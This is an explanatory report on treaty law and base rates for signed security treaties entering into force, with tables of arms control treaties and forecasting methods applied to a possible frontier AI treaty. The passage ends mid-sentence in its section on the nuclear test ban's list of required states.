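# How often signed security treaties enter into force, and what that suggests for a frontier AI treaty

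## What must happen between signature and entry into force

Security treaties are written agreements between states, under international law, that limit weapons or military activity, such as the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia and the conventions against chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed a similar treaty for frontier AI, which would bind states to restrict or monitor the development of the most capable AI systems.

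How much risk a frontier AI treaty would remove depends in part on whether it takes effect, and some arms control treaties never do. Signature is one of several steps, and a treaty can stall at any of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty on their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1993, but it never entered into force. A less detailed treaty replaced it in 2002.

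### The stages of a treaty

Most of the rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in 1980. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains how governments apply them.

Governments begin by negotiating a text. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their countries because of their office, while other delegates generally carry a document called "full powers" that authorises them to do so. If the talks fail, lists of treaties will usually omit the attempt. If they succeed, the negotiators adopt the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. In smaller negotiations, every participant must consent. Adoption fixes the wording but does not oblige any state to join the treaty.

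The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a convenient example. A UN conference adopted it on 7 July 2017, with 122 states in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2022), which tracks the treaty. It opened for signature that September.

Signature is a government's formal endorsement of the agreed text. In most multilateral treaties it is "subject to ratification", so it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. A few treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone, which is far more common in treaties between two states than in multilateral ones. Governments can also decline to sign, as the United States has done with the 1997 landmine ban.

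Each signatory then needs approval at home. Ministries review the text and the legislature usually votes on it, though in some countries the executive decides alone, according to the *Ratification Kit* from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which lobbies governments to join the nuclear ban treaty. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. A treaty can stall before that vote without anyone rejecting it. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee doesn't act, the treaty stays before the committee from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

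Domestic approval allows a government to ratify a treaty but does not itself ratify it. Ratification is the international act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument of ratification, and the government deposits it with the treaty's depositary, the state or office that keeps its records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. Until the deposit, a parliament's vote has no international effect. There is generally no deadline, so a government can delay ratifying an approved treaty indefinitely.

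A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force. An entry-into-force clause specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify first. The 1967 Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees needed six states, and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement required twelve producing countries with at least 60% of the producers' votes, plus ten consuming countries with 60% of world imports. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs all 44 states named in the treaty. Where a treaty has no such clause, all the negotiating states must consent. States may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and each can normally end that arrangement by giving notice.

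The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications to enter into force. Honduras supplied the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect ninety days later, on 22 January 2021 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*).

States can leave a treaty after joining it, either on the terms it sets or with the consent of all the parties. Without a withdrawal clause or that consent, they may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and they must give at least twelve months' notice. A multilateral treaty normally survives even if departures take its membership below the number it needed to enter into force, but a two-party treaty ends when either side leaves. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019.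 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, cites the INF Treaty, which had no end date, as a case of withdrawal making a treaty ineffective. The United States left over Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the terms. Treaties can also expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did so in February 2026 with no successor.

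### What a signature commits a state to

A signatory that has not ratified a treaty owes none of its positive obligations, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. For example, if a treaty obliges its parties to destroy a stockpile of some weapon, a signatory need not destroy anything before it ratifies, but it would have trouble defending a decision to double the stockpile in the meantime. How much trouble is hard to say, since the article does not list forbidden acts.

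A signatory can also end the duty easily, by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. States that have ratified a treaty not yet in force have the same duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention does not define that phrase in years.

"Signed", "ratified by a state" and "in force" are three different outcomes, and each needs its own forecast. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969, and the United Kingdom deposited its ratification in June 1971, but the Convention entered into force only on 27 January 1980. For those eight and a half years, the United Kingdom had done everything the treaty required of a joining state but was not bound by it. Lawyers call a state in this position a "contracting State", and it becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it.

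A state can also withdraw its ratification. Russia did so for the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023, though it remains a signatory (Herre, Rosado and Roser, 2024, *Status of countries regarding the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*).

### Where adoption enters the estimate

A simple way to value a proposed treaty is to multiply three terms:

expected risk reduction = adoption × compliance × effectiveness

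Adoption here is the probability that a treaty is concluded, signed and in force among the states it needs by a stated date. Compliance is the probability that those states then keep to it, so a later withdrawal or breach counts against compliance and should not also lower the adoption figure. Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the treaty removes if those states keep to it.

Each term assumes that the one before it has succeeded. They are separate because each can fail while the others hold. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a new climate arrangement must enforce both participation and compliance. A treaty achieves nothing if every state joins but none complies, and it may achieve little if its members comply fully but the main polluters stay outside.

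Adoption splits further:

adoption = P(signed) × P(in force by a date | signed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a treaty a 30% chance of being signed by the necessary states within five years, and thinks a treaty signed in that window has a 50% chance of being in force ten years from now. The probability of adoption is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. With compliance at 0.7 and effectiveness at 0.4, the expected risk reduction is 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.042, or about 4% of the risk. A forecaster who assumes that every signed treaty enters into force gets 0.30 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, twice as much. This is probably the easiest mistake to make, because signing ceremonies make the news more often than committee inaction.

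The 50% figure is also an average over signing dates, since a treaty signed early has longer to collect its ratifications. Suppose the 30% chance of signature divides into a 10% chance in the first two years and a 20% chance in years three to five, and that the chance of entry into force by the deadline is 60% for an early signature and 45% for a later one. The total is still 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. But if the talks drag on and all 30% falls into the later window, the chance of adoption drops to 0.135.

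The formula gives no credit to a treaty that states sign but never bring into force, even though Article 18 or habit may restrain the signatories. A forecaster can account for this with an extra term. In the example, there is a 15% chance of a treaty that is signed but not in force by the deadline. If such a treaty did a tenth as much good as a binding one, it would add 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.0042, raising the total from 4.2% to about 4.6%. The right fraction depends on how states behave under unratified agreements and cannot be derived from the formula.

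The natural starting point for estimating whether a signed treaty will enter into force is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that had that outcome. The set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class, and the choice can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose a commuter's train was late on 30 of 200 weekdays last year, a base rate of 15%, but on 9 of the 20 snowy days, or 45%. If it is snowing this morning, the snowy days are a closer match, but there are so few that one more late train would have raised the rate by five points. Treaties involve the same trade-off. A class of all security treaties provides plenty of cases, but many are quite unlike an agreement between rival powers, while a class restricted to close matches may contain only a handful.

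### Fixing the event

None of this works until the forecaster defines success by specifying which states must be bound, by what kind of instrument, and by when.

The nuclear ban treaty shows that a treaty can enter into force without binding the states that have the weapons it bans. It entered into force three and a half years after its adoption, and in late November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to the UN report in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The same report puts the world's stock of nuclear warheads at more than 12,000. No nuclear-armed state had joined as of the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025), and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over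 Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) contrasts the treaty's members and signatories with a minority of 42 states: the nine with nuclear weapons and 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's weapons for protection.

A prediction made in the summer of 2017 that the ban treaty would be in force by the end of 2021 would have been right, but by then the treaty did not bind any state that has nuclear weapons. Supporters can reasonably argue that a broad legal norm against nuclear weapons was worth having, and the treaty did well by that measure. But a forecaster who needs to know how often treaties bind the states that hold the dangerous technology should not record it as a plain yes.

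There is reason to expect this problem to recur, because ratification is easiest for the states that give up least. To encourage countries to join the nuclear ban treaty, ICAN says that joining should present no major challenge to most countries without nuclear weapons, because they have already promised not to have them. A treaty that enters into force once any fifty states ratify it will tend to reach that number with such states. The drafters of the test ban treaty avoided this by naming the states that had to ratify, but their treaty is still not in force.

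The kind of instrument also matters because governments can often get much of what they want without a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush at first intended to reduce American nuclear forces without signing anything, and accepted a formal treaty in 2002 only because Russia insisted. If Russia had not insisted, a forecast of "an agreement on nuclear reductions" would have been right even though a forecast of "a ratified treaty on nuclear reductions" was wrong.

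A forecast of whether a treaty will enter into force needs a date. A treaty without a ratification deadline never officially fails, so it can stay pending forever and leave the question unanswered. START I, the predecessor of START II, was signed in 1991 and entered into force in late 1994, so a forecaster would have recorded a failure after two years but a success after four.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) makes some of these choices for an AI agreement. It assumes that the signatories are the member states of NATO and China, that the main restriction is a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, and that some states with smaller but still significant capabilities may stay outside. It does not set a date, because the paper is about how such an agreement should end. The treaty also may not need every one of these signatories. A forecaster who required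 all of NATO to ratify would have to record a failure if one small member's parliament ran late, even if the United States and China were both bound.

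## Counting signed security treaties: how many entered into force, and how soon

The second factor in the adoption formula is the chance that a signed treaty is in force by a given date. A forecaster can get a base rate for it by counting past treaties, recording for each one the date of signature, the date of entry into force if it has one, and the reason for including it. The arithmetic is quick, and errors tend to come from the choice of treaties or from dates copied without a check.

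### Choosing a list

SIPRI (2023), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has an annex of arms control and disarmament agreements. It gives the dates each agreement opened for signature and entered into force, and lists the states that had ratified it, or only signed it, by 1 January 2023. Universal treaties, which any state may join, are in a separate section from regional and bilateral ones. The annex includes agreements that never entered into force, such as its first entry, a 1925 convention on the arms trade. This matters for counting, because a list of only the treaties in force would show a success rate of 100%. Anyone repeating the count can check the updated annex in SIPRI (2026) for changes to the pending treaties.

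*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 agreements as the major arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. The paper is about American domestic politics, so it records the president's party and the Senate's vote, but not the date of entry into force. SIPRI supplies most of the missing dates.

Kreps's dataset for *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, on Harvard Dataverse, covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, not only those signed, and gives dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Dividing the agreements in force by all the rows would therefore give the chance that a proposed agreement takes effect, which already includes the chance that states sign it. A forecaster who multiplies that figure by a separate probability of signature double-counts the risk that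 talks fail. Estimating the chance that a signed agreement takes effect requires excluding every row without a signature date.

### Setting the inclusion rules

Of the 21 entries in SIPRI's universal section, 15 are treaties opened for signature since 1945 that restrict weapons, military activity or weapons material. Each treaty is counted once, without its later protocols and amendments. The count leaves out two treaties from 1925 and four entries on the laws of war and international crimes, such as the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute.

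The rule makes little difference here. Of the 15 arms treaties, 14 (93%) have entered into force. Adding the four entries on war and crimes gives 18 of 19 (95%), and also adding the two from 1925 gives 19 of 21 (90%).

Protocols and amendments matter more. Parties often want to change a treaty later, and a change usually needs ratifications of its own. The record of such changes is patchy:

- Parties to the convention on protecting nuclear material adopted an amendment in July 2005, and it entered into force in May 2016, almost 11 years later.
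- In 1999 the 30 parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe signed an agreement adapting it to the end of the Cold War. Only three had deposited ratifications by 2023.
- In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed agreements updating the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Russia ratified them and the United States did not.

It is better to list amendments separately, because counting them as treaties would lower the success rate and counting only the original treaties would leave them out. A separate list is particularly useful for assessing a proposed treaty that would rely on a technical threshold its parties expect to revise.

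Including other items would inflate the rate. Politically binding documents, such as the 1992 agreement on troop numbers in Europe, need no ratification, so they would count as automatic successes. Individual states also sign safeguards protocols with the International Atomic Energy Agency, of which SIPRI lists 141 in force and 13 signed but not in force, a rate of 92%. These protocols follow a single model text, and the 154 of them would dominate any list of separately negotiated treaties.

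The times to entry into force below run from the date a treaty was signed or opened for signature. Counting from adoption instead would add two months for the nuclear ban treaty, which was adopted in July 2017 and opened for signature that September. A source may count a state as a party from the day it deposited its ratification, although the treaty usually binds the state only some weeks later.

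### The universal treaties

SIPRI gives these dates for the 15 universal arms treaties. The last column comes from its membership lists and shows whether the United States, Russia and China were all parties at the start of 2023.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | Entered into force | Years | All three parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 Dec 1959 | 23 Jun 1961 | 1.6 | Yes |
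| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 0.2 | No |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty | 11 Feb 1971 | 18 May 1972 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 18 May 1977 | 5 Oct 1978 | 1.4 | Yes |
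| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 3 Mar 1980 | 8 Feb 1987 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 10 Apr 1981 | 2 Dec 1983 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | 30 and counting | No |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 1.2 | No |
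| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 3 Dec 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | 1.7 | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 3 Jun 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 1.6 | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3.3 | No |

Fourteen of the 15 treaties entered into force, and the median wait was about 20 months. This suggests that a universal arms treaty that opens for signature almost always enters into force.

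The last column shows that only nine of the 15 treaties (60%) are in force with the United States, Russia and China all as parties. Nine of the first ten treaties meet this standard, and the exception is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which China never joined. None of the five treaties that opened for signature after the Chemical Weapons Convention meets it. If the six treaties that fall short were spread at random among the 15, the last five would all fall short about 0.2% of the time.

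That figure deserves some suspicion because it depends on a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. Older treaties have also had longer to gather members. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force, so the treaty did not yet bind all three powers on the date in the table. Even so, the 93% is not a good estimate for a treaty that needs great powers as members.

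### Regional and bilateral treaties

The regional section of the annex contains 14 treaties once the politically binding documents and the later amendments are set aside.

| Treaty | Signed, opened or adopted | Entered into force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (nuclear-free zone, Latin America) | 14 Feb 1967 | 22 Apr 1968 | 1.2 |
| Rarotonga (nuclear-free zone, South Pacific) | 6 Aug 1985 | 11 Dec 1986 | 1.3 |
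| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 2.0 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights) | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 9.8 |
| Bangkok (nuclear-free zone, Southeast Asia) | 15 Dec 1995 | 27 Mar 1997 | 1.3 |
| Pelindaba (nuclear-free zone, Africa) | 11 Apr 1996 | 15 Jul 2009 | 13.3 |
| Florence Agreement (former Yugoslavia) | 14 Jun 1996 | 14 Jun 1996 | 0 |
| Inter-American firearms convention | 14 Nov 1997 | 1 Jul 1998 | 0.6 |
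| Inter-American convention on weapons transparency | 7 Jun 1999 | 21 Nov 2002 | 3.5 |
| Southern African firearms protocol | 14 Aug 2001 | 8 Nov 2004 | 3.2 |
| Nairobi small arms protocol | 21 Apr 2004 | 5 May 2006 | 2.0 |
| West African small arms convention | 14 Jun 2006 | 29 Sep 2009 | 3.3 |
| Semipalatinsk (nuclear-free zone, Central Asia) | 8 Sep 2006 | 21 Mar 2009 | 2.5 |
| Kinshasa small arms convention | 19 Nov 2010 | 8 Mar 2017 | 6.3 |

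All 14 treaties entered into force, but many of them require little of their members or involve no serious rivals. The count also leaves out the ten protocols that the five nuclear-free zone treaties include for outside powers. The zones' own members have no nuclear weapons, so most of the protocols are for states that do. Signatories typically promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone or not to test them there. All five treaties are in force, but at the start of 2023 only two of the ten protocols, both attached to the Latin American treaty, had every invited state as a party. The United States had signed six of the other eight but ratified none of them, and no nuclear power had signed the Southeast Asian protocol.

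SIPRI's bilateral section has eight treaties, all between Washington and Moscow, and all but START II entered into force. It leaves out the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first took effect and the second did not, so the corrected count is eight of ten, or 80% instead of 88%.

### Fifteen agreements between Washington and Moscow

Kreps and colleagues' list contains all ten bilateral agreements plus five multilateral ones. The two sets of results overlap heavily, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The dates below are from SIPRI, except those for the SALT agreements.

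| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (Limited) Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 0.2 | Nuclear tests |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 0.7 | Weapons in space |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 1.7 | Spread of nuclear weapons |
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 0.4 | Missile defence |
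| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 0.4 | Strategic offensive arms |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 Jul 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | 16.4 | Nuclear tests |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 | 11 Dec 1990 | 14.5 | Nuclear tests |
| SALT II | 18 Jun 1979 | Never | – | Strategic offensive arms |
| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 0.5 | Intermediate-range missiles |
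| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 2.0 | Conventional forces |
| START I | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 3.3 | Strategic offensive arms |
| START II | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | – | Strategic offensive arms |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | – | Nuclear tests |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1 Jun 2003 | 1.0 | Strategic offensive arms |
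| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 0.8 | Strategic offensive arms |

Kreps and colleagues give 2009 as the year New START was signed, but the United States and Russia signed it in April 2010. Using 2009 would wrongly exclude the treaty from the group that took effect within a year of signature.

Twelve of the 15 treaties entered into force (80%). Only ten did so within five years of signature (67%), because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions did not enter into force until 1990. Six of the 15 are still in force today (40%), including the conventional forces treaty, in which Russia stopped taking part in 2015. The ABM Treaty, SALT I, the INF Treaty, START I, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty and New START all took effect and later ended, but they still count as adopted.

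The outcome being counted needs exact wording. The United States and Russia both ratified START II but never exchanged the instruments of ratification, for reasons tied to missile defence. The treaty therefore never entered into force, but it would count as a success if the outcome were worded as "ratified by both sides".

Agreements seem to have had more difficulty entering into force when they limited strategic nuclear forces or the testing that supported them. Six of the agreements limited strategic offensive arms, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and their warheads. Four of those six entered into force, all within five years. Of the four that restricted nuclear tests, three entered into force, but only one within five years. The other five, on space, proliferation, missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces, all entered into force within two years.

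The choice of "major" agreements also affects the result. The list omits eight annex treaties that both governments joined, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seabed Treaty and Open Skies. All eight entered into force, so adding them would raise the rate from 12 of 15 (80%) to 20 of 23 (87%). Adding only the two 1990s updates to the ABM Treaty and the conventional forces treaty, which never entered into force, would lower it to 12 of 17 (71%). Each of these counts is defensible, so a forecaster has to say which one they are using.

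### How long treaties wait

The counts below show how many treaties in each group had entered into force by each anniversary of signature, because a percentage with no time limit would not show how long they took. The bilateral row includes the SALT agreements.

| Group | Treaties | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 15 | 2 (13%) | 9 (60%) | 13 (87%) | 14 (93%) | 14 (93%) |
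| Regional | 14 | 2 (14%) | 6 (43%) | 11 (79%) | 13 (93%) | 14 (100%) |
| Bilateral | 10 | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| All of the above | 39 | 8 (21%) | 20 (51%) | 30 (77%) | 33 (85%) | 36 (92%) |
| Washington–Moscow list | 15 | 6 (40%) | 9 (60%) | 10 (67%) | 10 (67%) | 12 (80%) |

Multilateral treaties tend to start slowly and keep gaining ratifications, while bilateral treaties either enter into force quickly or stall. This is roughly what one would expect, since two governments can finish their approvals in a few months if both want to, but if either refuses, no other country's ratification can make up for it.

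After a treaty is signed, how long it has already waited helps forecast whether it will enter into force. Nine of the 39 treaties were not in force after five years. Three of the nine, the nuclear material convention, Open Skies and the Kinshasa convention, entered into force in the next five years. Three more took between 13 and 17 years. The other three, SALT II, START II and the comprehensive test ban, never have. In this very small sample, a treaty not in force after five years therefore had about a one-in-three chance of entering into force before its tenth anniversary.

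Among treaties with a separate ratification stage, the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force fastest, in 66 days. Three governments negotiated it, and all three wanted it in force. The Florence Agreement had no such stage because it took effect the day its parties adopted it. The slowest was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons and took 16 years to enter into force. The United States and the Soviet Union replaced its verification protocol in 1990, the US Senate approved the treaty with no votes against, and it entered into force that December. The timing suggests that disagreement over checking compliance held it up.

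A treaty can also gather many ratifications without entering into force. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* (2026) compares how fast five treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gained members after opening for signature. The nuclear ban treaty fell behind the other four after about three and a half years. It sped up after the COVID-19 pandemic and has since gained members at much the same pace as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at the same age, though from a lower base. By Norwegian People's Aid's count, the comprehensive test ban had 178 states parties at the end of 2025 and the nuclear ban had 74. Yet the nuclear ban is in force and the test ban is not, because only the test ban requires ratification by particular states. Ratification counts over time are therefore a good measure of support, but they predict entry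 into force poorly unless a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications.

### Treaties that are still waiting

A pending treaty should count as a failure only at the time limits it has reached. The comprehensive test ban opened for signature 30 years ago, so it counts as a failure at one, two, five and ten years. A treaty signed three years ago and still pending counts as a failure at one and two years, but nobody yet knows its five-year result. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation stops before the outcome is known.

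In August 2020 a summit approved an agreement amending the Southern African firearms protocol. Seven states must ratify the amendment, and on 1 January 2023, 2.4 years later, it had still not entered into force. If a forecaster calculating the five-year rate for regional instruments includes this amendment and the 1999 adaptation of the European conventional forces treaty, the total is 16 instruments. Eleven of them entered into force within five years, but the forecaster could handle the amendment in several ways because fewer than five years had passed since its approval.

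Calling it a failure gives 11 of 16, or 69%. Dropping it gives 11 of 15, or 73%, which throws away the information that it had already waited 2.4 years without taking effect. The better method uses the amendment for as long as it was under observation. Seven of the 16 instruments had entered into force before the 2.4-year mark, leaving nine still waiting, one of which is the amendment. Of the other eight, four entered into force before year five. So the estimate is

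7/16 + (9/16 × 4/8) = 0.72

or 72%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early. The correction is tiny here because only one instrument is censored. It would matter more on a list full of recent treaties, where calling every pending case a failure could make modern diplomacy look much worse than it is.

The opposite mistake is to permanently exclude pending treaties because they might still enter into force. This would remove the comprehensive test ban from the universal list and leave a record of 14 out of 14 treaties entering into force.

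### What fifteen cases can support

Twelve of the 15 agreements on the Washington–Moscow list entered into force, or 80%. If every agreement had the same underlying chance of entering into force, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. This range is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval. If the true chance were at the lower end, 12 or more of the 15 would enter into force only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, 12 or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time.

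| Count | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universal treaties, ever in force: 14 of 15 | 93% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Regional treaties, ever in force: 14 of 14 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Bilateral treaties, ever in force: 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Washington–Moscow list, ever in force: 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| Washington–Moscow list, within five years: 10 of 15 | 67% | 38% to 88% |
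| Strategic offensive arms, ever in force: 4 of 6 | 67% | 22% to 96% |
| Universal, in force with the US, Russia and China: 9 of 15 | 60% | 32% to 84% |

These ranges suggest that a signed security treaty is more likely than not to take effect eventually. The data don't show whether the five-year rate for agreements between the two nuclear superpowers is nearer 45% or 85%. They provide almost no precise information about limits on strategic arms, even though those may be the closest match to an agreement between two rival states to limit their most valued technology.

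Two of the three agreements that never took effect limited strategic offensive arms, but this is also weak evidence that such agreements fail more often. If the three failures had been distributed at random among the 15 agreements, at least two would have been among the six strategic ones about 34% of the time. There may well be a real difference, but this list can't establish it.

The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals. First, the cases are not independent. Washington and Moscow signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I on the same day, and the two took effect together. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty also entered into force together. Treating each pair as one event leaves ten successes in 13, with an interval from 46% to 95%. Second, the underlying chance has probably changed over time. Ten of the 11 agreements signed before 1993 eventually entered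 into force, compared with two of the four signed since. Four cases are too few to measure a decline, but they are a reason not to assume that the average since 1963 still holds.

A forecaster can still give a single probability for the next treaty when the interval is wide. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Ten of 15 becomes 11 of 17, or 65%, and four of six becomes five of eight, or 63%. The rule pulls estimates from small samples towards 50% and keeps a perfect record from producing certainty. The regional treaties' 14 of 14 becomes 15 of 16, or 94%. For a binding agreement between major rivals, either 65% or 63% is a reasonable starting point. The wider the interval, the more readily the forecaster should move away from that figure given specific evidence about the treaty.

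### Quoting a rate

The share of signed security treaties that entered into force depends on which treaties are counted, which outcome is measured and what time limit is set. In the same records, 100% of regional treaties entered into force, 93% of universal ones did, 80% of the major Washington–Moscow agreements did, and 67% of those did within five years. None of the five newest universal treaties is in force with the United States, Russia and China all bound. Quoting one percentage without its list, outcome and time limit is a common mistake, and it would let an advocate of a treaty choose the first figure and a sceptic the last, both accurately.

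The choice of entry-into-force rate changes the adoption estimate. With a 30% chance of signature, a 93% chance of entry into force gives a 28% chance of adoption, and a 67% chance gives 20%. The 93% rate comes from treaties that any state could join and counts entry into force at any time. The 67% rate comes from agreements between nuclear rivals. Of the 15 major arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia both signed from 1963 to 2010, ten entered into force within five years of signature.

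## Reading the entry-into-force clause: the nuclear test ban and its 44 required states

Of the 15 universal arms treaties opened for signature since 1945, only the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force. It has more than twice as many ratifications as the nuclear weapons ban, which is in force, but its entry-into-force clause requires ratification by 44 specific states. A forecaster can read such a clause in a few minutes on the day a treaty opens for signature, and doing so can change the forecast more than refining the base rate.

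### Four kinds of clause

The simplest entry-into-force clause requires a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, the landmine ban 40, the cluster munitions convention 30, and the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear weapons ban 50 each. Any states can count toward the total, so no government can block the treaty alone.

Other clauses name a few required states and set a minimum number of ratifications. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by its three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and by 40 other signatories. It did not require France or China, which also had nuclear weapons by 1968 but did not join until 1992. The Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention each needed ratification by 22 governments, and the Outer Space Treaty by five, including the same three depositaries in each case.

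A treaty between two states needs both to ratify it. New START took effect when Washington and Moscow exchanged their instruments of ratification. Small groups of states sometimes use the same rule. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification by its three original parties, and the Antarctic Treaty needed it from all 12 signatories.

Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. If one of them does not ratify, the treaty cannot enter into force, even if every other country in the world does.

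The table below groups the 15 universal arms treaties by their entry-into-force clause. The last column shows whether the United States, Russia and China were all parties at the start of 2023.

| Clause | Treaties | In force | In force with all three powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any states, up to a number | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Named states plus a number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every original party or every listed state | 3 | 2 | 1 |

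All eight treaties that required only a set number of ratifications entered into force, but only four of them bind all three powers: the conventions on environmental modification, the protection of nuclear material, certain conventional weapons and chemical weapons. The four treaties that required ratification by named states as well as a set number did better. That may have little to do with the clause, since all four opened for signature between 1967 and 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted such agreements and largely wrote them together.

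### How the test ban got its list

In November 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, to negotiate a test ban. Talks began in January 1994. *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson 2018), a briefing written in 2013, names Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt as the loudest advocates in the talks of a list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Each had a plausible motive. Russia and the United Kingdom were giving up testing and did not want India, Pakistan and Israel to remain free to test. Pakistan made its signature depend on India's. Egypt had long complained that Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

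The negotiators needed a rule that would include India, Israel and Pakistan without describing them as nuclear powers, a status the Non-Proliferation Treaty denies them. An earlier draft drew the list from the states due to host stations in the treaty's monitoring network, but India withdrew its stations in June 1996. The final text uses reactors. According to Annex 2, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a state is on the list if it meets three conditions:

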